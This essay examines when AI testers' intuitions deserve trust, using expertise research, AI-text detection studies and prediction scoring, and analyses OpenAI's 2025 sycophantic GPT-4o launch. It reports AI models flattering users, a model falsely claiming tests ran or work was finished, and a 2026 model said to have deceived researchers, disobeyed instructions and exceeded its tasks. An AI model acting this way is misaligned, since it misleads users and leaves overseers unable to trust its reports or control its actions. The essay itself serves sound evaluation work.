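Gary Klein works in a tradition called naturalistic decision making, which studies skilled people at work. In the 1980s he and his colleagues asked how commanders of firefighting crews make good decisions with no time to compare options. Most commanders considered only one plan, rather than the two the researchers had expected. That plan came to mind because the fire resembled others they had seen. They imagined carrying it out, adjusted it if they foresaw a problem, and acted.

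Kahneman belonged to the heuristics and biases tradition, whose researchers look for errors in judgment. The tradition goes back to a 1954 book in which Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies and found that simple statistical formulas predicted more accurately than clinicians in almost every one. Kahneman read the book while assessing candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. He felt sure how each candidate would do, and he kept feeling sure about new candidates even after results from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no predictive value.

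Kahneman and Klein agreed that skilled intuition is a form of recognition. A person notices something familiar in a situation and remembers the answer that goes with it. This can work only if the situation contains cues that go with the outcome and the person has been able to learn them through long practice and quick, clear feedback. A building about to collapse probably gives early signs, as does a baby developing an infection, so experienced fire commanders and nurses can learn to read them. Stock pickers can't learn such cues, because any public information that predicted a share's price would already have changed the price. Philip Tetlock's long study of political experts found that their long-range forecasts were no better than those of untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein concluded that long-range political forecasting is impossible, however much experience the forecaster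 has.

Randomness alone doesn't rule out skill. Poker players lose many hands they played well, but good play still wins over time, and people do learn it. Random sampling likewise makes a model's behavior harder to learn, but not impossible.

Kahneman and Klein also agreed that confidence is a poor guide to accuracy. People can't tell whether their own intuition comes from skill or from a mental shortcut. Their confidence depends largely on whether the evidence fits together, so several weak, overlapping observations can make them very confident. For example, a tester who has tried ten slight variations of a favourite prompt is likely to feel very sure. To decide whether to believe someone's intuition, Kahneman and Klein recommend looking at how predictable the task is and what opportunity the person has had to learn it.

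### Skilled at one task, unskilled at the next

*Competence in experts* (Shanteau, 1992) argued that psychologists disagreed about experts because they had studied different kinds. Researchers who studied decisions had mostly looked at people who judge human behaviour, such as clinical psychologists, while researchers who studied thinking had mostly looked at people who work with stable things, such as physicists. The review found good judgment among livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, chess masters, accountants and grain inspectors, and poor judgment among stockbrokers, psychiatrists, court judges, college admissions officers and intelligence analysts.

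Nurses, physicians and auditors are skilled at some tasks in their field and not at others. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise, and they think it is the rule among professionals. An auditor may be reliable on unpaid invoices and much less so on signs of fraud, and weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail. Success at the first task can make the expert, and everyone else, too confident about the second.

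Testers' expertise seems bound to be fractionated in this way. Judging a transcript is like inspecting a grain sample, since it stays the same however often they read it. But testers want to know how the model will behave with other people, and predicting that is more like a psychiatrist's job.

### Whether a model keeps its habits

A single version of a model behaves in many regular ways. In an experiment for *Forty Questions* (2026), a program received one-word answers from ten models under random code names and compared them with stored profiles. With two answers to each of about 95 questions, it identified all ten. These included three pairs from the same developer, so the program could tell versions within a family apart. With only ten models, the true success rate could be as low as 69%. The program also compared answers statistically, which no human reader does, so the result shows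 only that there are patterns to recognise.

The model behind a name can change, however. Google replaced the model behind the identifier gemini-3.7-flash between two rounds of the fairness tests in *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026), and documented the change. For *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026), researchers put the same questions to Claude Sonnet 5 every day for 30 days and also asked for its knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training data end. It usually answered January 2026, but on six days it answered August. On those days its comments were also 16% longer, and it gave proposed reforms lower scores. The researchers suspect that users were getting a different model or configuration under the same name, and they think a user could have noticed only by asking the model about itself. If they are right, impressions of Sonnet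 5 formed that week may not apply to the model usually offered under that name.

Retraining can change a model's habits by accident as well as on purpose. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, tested whether language models could predict the accidental changes. They trained 17 models on 32 datasets, some deliberately flawed, and measured 16 kinds of bad behaviour, such as sycophancy, before and after. The forecasting models read about the model and the data, then estimated the chance that each behaviour would increase. On a test set where half the answers were yes, Claude Fable 5 was right 51.0% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 48.8%, which is no better than guessing.

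A simple formula that combined four numbers was right 69.7% of the time. The numbers were two ratings that a language model gave the data, the share of earlier training runs in which the behaviour had increased, and how often the model already showed the behaviour. The regularities across retraining are therefore weak but real, and the formula was more accurate than an overall judgment, as Meehl would have expected. Chen and colleagues measured behaviour with multiple-choice questions, so their results may not carry over to conversation.

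Knowing how one version of a model behaves helps a tester guess how the next will behave, but this knowledge starts to go out of date as soon as the developer retrains the model. Testers can sometimes keep using the same version by requesting a dated one through the API. The fairness auditors, for example, used the same April 2025 snapshot of GPT-4.1 in both rounds.

### Whether testers find out if they were right

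Larrick and Feiler write in *Expertise in Decision Making* that people learn from experience only if it gives them "immediate, accurate feedback about relationships in the world". Testers can get excellent feedback on some questions. For example, someone who thinks that mentioning a deadline makes a model skip its checks can send the prompt ten times with the deadline and ten times without it, and find out within the hour. Askell regularly gets this kind of practice by changing a message and watching how the reply changes.

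Testers get slow feedback, or none, on impressions about what will happen after a model is released. Suppose a tester feels that a new version will make people rely on it too much. To check this, the company would have to follow users for months, and by then it will probably have replaced the model. Nobody tells the tester whether the hunch was right. Colleagues may have agreed at the time, but that shows only that they had the same impression.

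Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein cite the psychologist Robin Hogarth's example of an early 20th-century physician who was good at predicting which patients on his ward would develop typhoid. He checked each suspicion by feeling the patient's tongue and didn't wash his hands between patients, so he spread the disease himself. A tester who suspects a model of flattery and keeps asking questions until it flatters them is in a similar position, because the follow-up questions help produce the reply that confirms the suspicion.

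Once a company acts on a tester's warning, users' reactions can no longer show whether the warning was justified. If a tester predicts that users will find a model condescending, and the developers soften its tone before launch, a lack of complaints doesn't show whether the tester was right. The team can avoid this problem by counting condescending replies from the original model before changing it.

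### What experience teaches people about AI text

Researchers have tested people's intuition about AI writing mostly by asking whether a person or a model wrote a text. For *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) hired freelancers to read articles, half by journalists and half by language models. In the first batch of 60 articles, four people who never used language models, or didn't use them for writing, did little better than chance. Five people who used them heavily for writing and editing were highly accurate.

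| Readers | AI articles they caught | Human articles they wrongly called AI | Average confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four without writing experience | 57% | 52% | 4.03 |
| Five with writing experience | 93% | 3–4% | 4.39 |

Experienced readers were more than 20 times as likely to call an article AI-written when it was than when a person had written it. For the other readers, the ratio was about 1.1, although they were nearly as confident. Across all five batches, a majority vote of the experienced readers was wrong about one article in 300.

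The researchers first found one excellent reader, then recruited four more with similar backgrounds, who also all did well. That is better evidence than picking out the top scorers afterwards. Still, there were only five readers, and people who edit for a living may have been careful readers before they used a chatbot. None of them received feedback during the study, but they had probably had plenty at work, since people who edit a chatbot's drafts always know which drafts came from the chatbot.

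Knowing the subject doesn't seem to be enough to make a tester's intuition about a model reliable. The systematic review *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026) covers an experiment in which 63 university lecturers recognised 57% of AI-written academic passages and 64% of human ones. A physician who tests a medical chatbot may therefore judge its medical content well without having any special insight into the model.

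Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025), in *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, tested the effect of feedback. They showed 254 Czech speakers 17 pairs of short passages, each with one by a person and one by GPT-4o, and randomly chose who would see the right answer after every pair. People with feedback told the two apart 65% of the time, and people without it 55%. With feedback, the odds of a correct answer rose by about 5% with each pair, more than doubling over the session. People without feedback did not improve.

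Feedback also made people's confidence a better guide to their accuracy. Without it, people were right less than half the time when they gave the highest confidence rating. Many assumed the passage they found easier to read was the human one, but those who got feedback relied on this much less. How often a person used AI did not predict accuracy in either group. This seems to contradict Russell and colleagues, but their inexperienced readers included people who regularly used AI for other things. Close work on AI prose may have been what helped, and a general question about how often people use AI would not measure that.

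Experience can stop helping when the model changes. Russell's third expert caught between 87% and 100% of articles by GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. OpenAI then released o1-pro, which used more contractions and slang. This expert had come to treat informality as a human trait, and caught five of the 30 o1-pro articles. When the researchers told o1-pro to disguise its style, the expert caught none. The other four experts still caught at least 87% in both batches. Without feedback, the third expert had no way of knowing that a trusted cue had become misleading.

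Testers usually have to tell one model from its successor, which is harder than telling AI prose from human prose. There seems to be no published experiment in which experienced people had to name the model that wrote a reply.

There is less evidence on whether people can predict a model's behaviour. In *Neural Transparency* (2025), people wrote instructions for an emotional-support chatbot and predicted how strongly it would show various traits. For empathy, their predictions had a correlation of 0.68 with a measure taken from the model's internal activity, so they had a fair idea of which instructions would make it more empathetic. But they overestimated desirable traits and underestimated undesirable ones, so their predictions are good enough for ranking two sets of instructions but poor for deciding whether either is safe. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024)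 also describes how people infer from a few answers what else a model can do. A model that is better on every question can still cause more errors if its good answers persuade people to use it for questions it gets wrong.

### Cues that experts can't name

Researchers in Klein's tradition would object to dismissing a tester who says only that something feels off. Nurses in a newborn intensive care unit could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before the blood test came back positive, but at first they couldn't explain how. Interviewers took them through particular cases step by step and drew out a list of signs. Some were new to the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs in adults. The researchers confirmed the signs with nurses at another hospital and built a training course on them.

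Russell and colleagues came close to testing whether expert readers of AI text can also detect more than they can explain. They paid five experts to list the clues they used, compiled the lists into a guidebook, and gave it to o1-pro with instructions to write articles that would fool readers who used it. A majority of the experts still identified all 30 articles as AI-written. GPT-4o, given the same guidebook, caught only one, whether or not it was told to reason step by step.

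This suggests that the experts were using more than they had written down, though o1-pro may not have followed the guidebook fully, or GPT-4o may have applied it badly. The experts also became less sure, giving the lowest confidence rating to 15% of the articles in that batch, although their majority vote was right every time.

The nurses' intuition could be trusted because blood tests regularly showed whether they had been right, and because the signs they relied on held up in a second hospital. Their example doesn't support trusting a hunch that nobody checks, so a team should test a tester's intuition too. A colleague can go through the transcripts with the tester and ask at which sentence the feeling began and what the old model would have written there. The answers are only possible explanations, because people can invent reasons for their choices, as the choice blindness experiments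 found. If the tester mentions that the model restates the question before disagreeing, the colleague can count restatements in fresh replies from both versions.

### Four tasks, sorted

Kahneman and Klein's conditions give different verdicts on different parts of a tester's work.

| Task | Stable cues? | Feedback | Trust in the intuition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting a known failure | Yes, until the developer retrains the model | Minutes | High if the tester sees the failure, lower if they don't |
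| Noticing a change of tone from a familiar predecessor | Yes, for style | A day, if someone runs a blinded comparison | Good reason to check, weak on size and cause |
| Estimating how often a behaviour occurs | Too faint to see in a few chats | Immediate if the tester counts, otherwise none | Low |
| Predicting effects on users over months | Unknown | Months later or never | Very low |

A programmer who has seen a model falsely report that it ran tests will recognise the pattern again and can confirm it by checking the log. After dozens of confirmed cases, the programmer has the kind of recognition that Klein's fire commanders showed. This intuition is less reliable when a session seems clean, because a retrained model may fail in a way that looks different.

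Intuition is also well suited to recognizing changes in tone. Kahneman and Klein think experts are good at sensing when a situation doesn't fit a familiar pattern, and a tester who used the old version every day has a detailed sense of its tone to compare against. But sensing a change doesn't reveal its cause. In the Claude Code incident of 2026, many users correctly felt that the tool had become worse but blamed the wrong cause.

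Counting is a better way to estimate a rate than intuition. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies that compared human judgment with mechanical rules, mainly in psychology and medicine. The rules did better in 63 studies and people did better in eight, with no difference in the rest. Much of the rules' advantage comes from consistency. In a 1970 study, Lewis Goldberg built a formula that imitated how each of 29 clinicians used a set of test scores, and the formulas almost always made better diagnoses than the clinicians they imitated. A tester's written definition of flattery, applied the same way to every reply, may similarly beat the tester's overall impression.

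Forecasts of how a model will perform over months of use are the hardest to judge. They may be as hopeless as long-range political forecasts, or there may be predictive cues that nobody has yet had the feedback to learn. Until someone collects that feedback, a tester's long experience with models is little reason to prefer their forecast to anyone else's.

### A record of predictions

A tester can create the missing feedback by writing down predictions with dates and probabilities and having someone score them later, as people who forecast AI progress already do. Ajeya Cotra, who writes for the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, registered predictions in a survey in December 2024 and scored them a year later. Her predictions were somewhat too high for benchmark scores and much too low for AI companies' revenue. The survey's forecasters as a group were about right on benchmarks and also too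 low on revenue, according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. Without dated records, they might have remembered only that they had expected fast progress.

Such records can also give reason to doubt reputations. In *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the Forecasting Research Institute scored 38 forecasts from a 2022 tournament with 169 participants and found that subject experts and people with strong forecasting records did about equally well overall. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, lists 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among 69 of its own predictions. That 48% hit rate is hard to interpret as a measure of skill, because anyone can raise a hit rate by predicting safer things. Forecasters can address this by giving probabilities. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) lists, for each of five areas,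 one task that its forecaster thought AI had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year and one with about a 20% chance. If the forecaster is well calibrated, AI should manage about four of the five likelier tasks and one of the other five.

Each tester's entry needs the exact model version, the kind of conversation, a predicted result that another person can check, a date for checking it and a probability. The following examples are invented.

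| Prediction about the new version | Scored | Probability | Came true? | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opens with praise in over 20 of 100 career-advice chats | Next day | 80% | Yes | 0.04 |
| Refuses more of 200 fixed medical questions than the old version | Next day | 60% | No | 0.36 |
| Claims unfinished work is done in at least 5 of 50 coding tasks | Next week | 90% | Yes | 0.01 |
| Draws more complaints about condescension in its first three months | After three months | 30% | No | 0.09 |

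The penalty is the squared distance between the probability $p$ and the outcome $y$, which is 1 if the prediction came true and 0 if it didn't. Its average is the Brier score:

$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower is better. This tester scores 0.125, and someone who always answered 50% would score 0.25.

The comparison should usually be stricter than that, and the tester's record should have to beat a forecast based only on the usual share of bad releases. Only about 22% of the test cases in Chen and colleagues' benchmark turned out badly, so a forecaster who always predicted "no problem" would have been right 78% of the time. A tester who tends to approve new models will look just as accurate if most releases are fine. On the same benchmark, always giving a 22% chance of a bad outcome would have scored 0.17, against 0.134 for the formula.

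Four predictions are too few to show skill. If half of the predicted events happen, a tester who is right 70% of the time needs about 47 predictions for an 80% chance of showing that they aren't guessing. Someone who makes six short-term predictions for each of eight releases a year would reach that number in about a year, but would need somewhat longer if predictions about the same release tend to succeed or fail together. Someone who makes only one prediction per release, about the following three months, would need almost six years.

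A tester may have good intuition about some kinds of task and poor intuition about others, so the team should score each kind separately. If a tester makes 40 good predictions about tone and ten poor ones about refusals, the respectable average hides the poor record on refusals, which the team needs to know about before the next release. The tester should also record impressions that seem too vague to defend and mark them as hunches. If these come true as often as the reasoned predictions, the team has reason to take the tester's next hunch seriously.

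## How much should a tester's warning count when the metrics look good?

A tester's warning should count more when testers warn about faulty models much more often than about sound ones, and when the metrics don't measure the fault they suspect. In April 2025, OpenAI's testers were uneasy about an update to GPT-4o, but its metrics looked good. OpenAI trusted the metrics and released the update, then began withdrawing it within days.

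### How OpenAI came to launch the update

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their replies and making high-scoring replies more likely, and one of the changes added a score based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI later concluded that users' feedback can favour agreeable replies, and that the changes together had weakened the main score, which had been limiting flattery.

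OpenAI's offline evaluations, the fixed test sets it runs before a launch, generally looked good for the new version, HH. So did the A/B test, in which OpenAI compared the ratings and habits of a small number of users who tried HH with those of other users. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times report that draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, describes HH as the standout among a handful of candidates. Four employees told the reporters that users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back to it daily.

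None of the launch evaluations tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update rather than hold it back "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers".

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday, April 24 and finished it on Friday. Users complained at once. When one user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". On Monday, April 28, OpenAI began restoring the previous version.

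OpenAI called the launch "the wrong call" and promised to let qualitative signals block future launches even when A/B tests look good. The possible grounds for blocking a launch included hallucination, deception, reliability and personality. OpenAI also promised to add sycophancy tests to the launch process and planned a trial phase for volunteers.

### Whether the testers had found the flattery

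OpenAI and its employees gave different accounts of what the testers noticed. OpenAI wrote that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing, because some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style. But a member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told the Times that the team had said HH felt off. The Times reported that HH tried too hard to prolong conversations with users and praised them excessively. Three employees said the team had created a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

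Both accounts could be partly true. A Slack channel isn't a formal objection in a launch review, and OpenAI acknowledges that its staff had been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while. Excessive praise is also a matter of tone, so one tester could call it a style problem while another called it sycophancy. Neither source is ideal, because the employees were speaking months later, when the outcome of the launch was known, and OpenAI was explaining its own mistake.

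Almost any update to a model's personality will change its tone, so a tester who warns that the tone has changed will also warn about many sound updates. Testers would seldom warn that a sound model praises users for bad ideas, so this warning should count for more.

### One hit

To know how good testers' warnings are, we would need to count four kinds of launch.

| | Model turned out faulty | Model turned out sound |
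|---|---|---|
| **Testers warned** | GPT-4o, April 2025 | No published count |
| **Testers did not warn** | Possibly GPT-4o, March 2025 | No published count |

Testers' hit rate is the share of faulty models they warn about, and their false-alarm rate is the share of sound models they warn about. The April case is one hit, but testers who felt uneasy about every model would have had the same hit. The case became public because the launch went wrong, and nobody has published how often OpenAI's testers felt uneasy about models that proved sound.

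The March entry concerns GG, the version that OpenAI restored. After the April launch, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates, which included GG, had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. The public record doesn't show whether testers had objected to GG. If they hadn't, they caught only one of the two flattering updates. They may also have judged HH against GG, which already flattered too much.

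### What one warning is worth

Suppose that 5% of candidate models have a serious fault, and that a tester issues warnings for 60% of the faulty models and 20% of the sound ones. These rates are invented. Out of 1,000 candidates, 50 are faulty and 950 are sound. The tester issues warnings for 30 faulty models and 190 sound ones, so only 30 of the 220 warnings, or 14%, concern a faulty model.

The same calculation is shorter in odds:

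$$\frac{P(\text{fault} \mid \text{warning})}{P(\text{sound} \mid \text{warning})} = \frac{P(\text{fault})}{P(\text{sound})} \times \frac{h}{f}$$

Here $h$ is the hit rate and $f$ is the false-alarm rate. The likelihood ratio of a warning is $h/f$, which is 3 in this example, so one warning raises the odds of a fault from 1:19 to 3:19.

How much a warning should count depends heavily on the tester's false-alarm rate. If the tester warns about 40% of sound models, which is plausible for a complaint as vague as "the tone has changed", a warning raises the chance of a fault only from 5% to 7%. A specific complaint made about 40% of faulty models and 4% of sound ones raises it to 34%, even though the tester misses more faults than with the vague one.

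The starting chance of a fault matters too, and 5% may be too low for updates like this one. OpenAI counted five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. If one in five such updates goes badly wrong, a single warning with a likelihood ratio of 3 raises the chance of a fault from 20% to 43%. Five updates are far too few to establish that rate.

A company can estimate its testers' false-alarm rate in a few years, because most launches are sound. Four warnings in 20 sound launches would put the rate between about 8% and 42%. The hit rate, the share of faulty models that testers flag, is harder to estimate, since a company with 20 launches a year, 5% of them faulty, would see only one faulty model a year. The company could speed this up by training a few versions that flatter users and mixing them in with the real candidates without telling the testers.

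### Three warnings

If three testers warn independently, their likelihood ratios multiply. If each warning has a ratio of 3, the combined ratio is 27, which raises the chance of a fault from 5% to 59%.

Testers who work in the same office and use the same chat channels are rarely independent. Suppose there are three testers, and there is some chance that the other two repeat the first tester's opinion, and that otherwise all three judge separately.

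| Chance that the other two follow the first | Likelihood ratio of three warnings | Chance of a fault |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 27 | 59% |
| 10% | 9.4 | 33% |
| 50% | 3.9 | 17% |
| 100% | 3 | 14% |

Even a 10% chance of copying removes much of the value of the extra warnings. When a sound model gets three warnings, copying is by far the most likely explanation, because three independent false alarms would happen only 0.8% of the time.

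The number of testers who stayed silent also matters, and OpenAI reported only that "some" testers had felt uneasy. If ten independent testers tried the model and three warned, the company should be less worried than it was before hearing from them. A faulty model would draw about six warnings from this panel and a sound one about two, so three warnings lower the chance of a fault from 5% to about 1%. This assumes that every tester was equally able to notice the fault. If only three of the ten had talked to the model about personal problems, and those three warned, the silence of the programmers on the panel should not reassure the company.

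A company with ten testers can't sensibly give each of them a veto. If each tester objects to 60% of faulty models and 20% of sound ones, at least one of the ten would object to 89% of sound models. Delaying the launch only when four or more object would stop 95% of faulty models and 12% of sound ones. These figures hold only if the testers give their verdicts separately, before talking to each other.

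### Metrics that measure something else

Good metrics are also evidence, with their own likelihood ratio. Suppose one tester has warned that a model flatters users, which puts the chance of a fault at 14%, and the metrics then look good.

| Good result | Chance if the model flatters too much | Chance if it doesn't | Chance of a fault afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| High scores in mathematics and coding | 85% | 90% | 13% |
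| Users prefer it in an A/B test | 75% | 50% | 19% |
| Passes a test for flattery | 20% | 90% | 3% |

A flattering model can still solve equations, so a good mathematics score hardly reduces a tester's suspicion that a model flatters its users. Lambert estimates that OpenAI's process produces something like hundreds of signals before a release, and remarks that with so many measurements it is easy to assume they are complete. But even a hundred good results don't weaken the tester's warning if a flattering model would be about as likely to produce them as a sound one.

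If users enjoy flattery, a good A/B result is misleading, because flattery improves the score. The rates in the table are invented, but OpenAI's diagnosis makes their direction plausible. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI found it had given too much weight in training to exchanges users liked. It had then picked HH from several candidates partly because users liked it. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder whom Lambert quotes, suspects that sycophancy arises when the person who writes a prompt also rates the reply. In an A/B test, users rate replies to their own prompts.

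Only a good result on a sycophancy test would have justified setting the warning aside, and OpenAI's launch process didn't include such a test. Its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

### The cost of a delay and the cost of a bad launch

A 14% chance of a fault means that the model is probably fine. Whether to launch it anyway depends on what each mistake would cost. If $C_{\text{delay}}$ is the cost of delaying a sound model and $C_{\text{launch}}$ is the extra cost of launching a faulty one instead of holding it back, a delay is the better choice when the chance of a fault $p$ satisfies

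$$p > \frac{C_{\text{delay}}}{C_{\text{delay}} + C_{\text{launch}}}$$

If a bad launch costs ten times as much as an unnecessary delay, the company should delay whenever the chance of a fault is above 9%, so one warning is enough. If it costs five times as much, the threshold is 17%, and the company needs a second warning or a more specific one to justify a delay. If it costs a hundred times as much, the threshold is 1%, so the company should hold back a model with a 5% chance of a fault, even if no tester has complained, until it has better evidence that the model is sound.

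The harm a personality update might do is hard to estimate. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, puts ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week, so a small harm per person adds up. But HH was easy to withdraw, and its problem was so blatant that users reported it within hours. A subtler fault might do more damage because it would stay in use for longer. After the rollback, GG was again the default model for hundreds of millions of people. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine who went to hospital and three who died. Its reporting can't establish how many of these crises would have happened with a less flattering model, but harm on that scale would justify delaying a launch even if its probability were quite modest.

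Companies can also test the hunch instead of delaying a release for long. Detecting a jump in flattery from 15% to 60% of replies takes only about 15 conversations with each version. OpenAI could have sent a set of bad business ideas to HH and GG and counted the compliments in an afternoon, which would have taken less work than the rollback. The test might still have missed the problem if GG flattered users almost as much as HH did, so the team would also have needed to set a maximum acceptable rate of flattery.

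### The case for the testers and the case against

Willison thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting automated evaluations and A/B tests over testers' vibe checks. OpenAI similarly wrote that the testers had noticed a problem that its other measurements missed. Lambert quotes Amazon founder Jeff Bezos as saying that when data and anecdotes disagree, the anecdotes are usually right, typically because the company is measuring the wrong thing.

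That describes the GPT-4o case well, but as a general rule it has the same weakness as the case itself. People remember the warnings that turned out to be right, while an executive who overrules uneasy testers and ships a good product has little reason to mention it.

Lambert also writes that "relying on qualitative judgments feels risky!" and that odd models are common in AI development. Many programmers still considered Claude 3.7 worse than its predecessor because of its hallucinations and strange behaviour, although Lambert thinks its problems were minor. If testers feel uneasy about every odd model, and most odd models are good enough to release, most of those warnings are false alarms. Lambert suggests that even HH may have been a better assistant for most purposes, failing only at personal reflection and debate.

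In *Evaluation blind spots and eliciting moving targets*, a post on a statistics blog, Jessica Hullman accepts that experts may notice subtle shifts better than benchmarks or crowds do. But Hullman doubts that their judgments of a model's personality are stable, or that they are a good guide to how risky an update is. People's sense of what is appropriate differs between people and changes as they learn what models can do. If Hullman is right, a company can't measure its testers' false-alarm rate once and rely on it for years.

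Hullman's point about risk is the stronger objection. Testers have had the chance to learn to recognise a change of tone in a familiar model, but the harm depends on what users do with the model afterwards. OpenAI admitted that it had not focused on how many people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. A tester who had not focused on this either could have noticed the flattery and reasonably thought it minor.

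The testers' unease was a good reason to stop and look for the cause, especially since none of the metrics covered flattery. It was a weaker reason to cancel the update, because a company that cancelled updates whenever somebody felt uneasy would probably discard many sound models. OpenAI's pledge covers stopping to investigate better than it covers cancelling. It allows a qualitative signal to block a launch but doesn't specify how many testers must object, how specific their objections must be, or what evidence would lift the block.

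### Launches since the pledge

No lab appears to have reported delaying a launch only because testers felt uneasy about a model whose metrics looked good. The best-known delays of 2026 happened for other reasons.

In August, OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model after internal evaluations of its hacking ability. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company said it "cannot rule out" critical capabilities. The company acted on a possibility, as it should when a mistake would be very harmful, but that possibility came from measurements.

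In September OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, a decision that Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) places in the context of a wider industry push to slow down. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model had disobeyed instructions in internal testing, tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI had expected a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, so this was a capable model blocked because of its behaviour, as the 2025 pledge allows. But deception that researchers can show in a log is much stronger evidence than a feeling that something is off.

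The launch of GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026 is closer to the GPT-4o case. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that the model had impressive benchmark results, but early testers complained that it got stuck in unproductive loops, gave confusing replies and declared tasks finished too soon. OpenAI released it anyway and suggested that some reviewers had missed last-minute improvements. That reply can be fair, because an impression applies only to the version the tester used. If a warning implies a 59% chance of a fault and a late fix has an even chance of removing it, the chance that the released model has the fault is about 29%.

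In this case the fixes don't seem to have been enough. Nine days after Keverenge's article, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that the model solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wants, and that most feedback was negative. People who write in about a new model are not a random sample of its users, and some may have read the early reviews. Still, Altman had conceded at the launch that OpenAI had "more work ahead of us on making the models nice to work with". OpenAI had evidently decided that an awkward but very capable model was worth releasing, and that may have been the right choice for users who mainly need hard problems solved.
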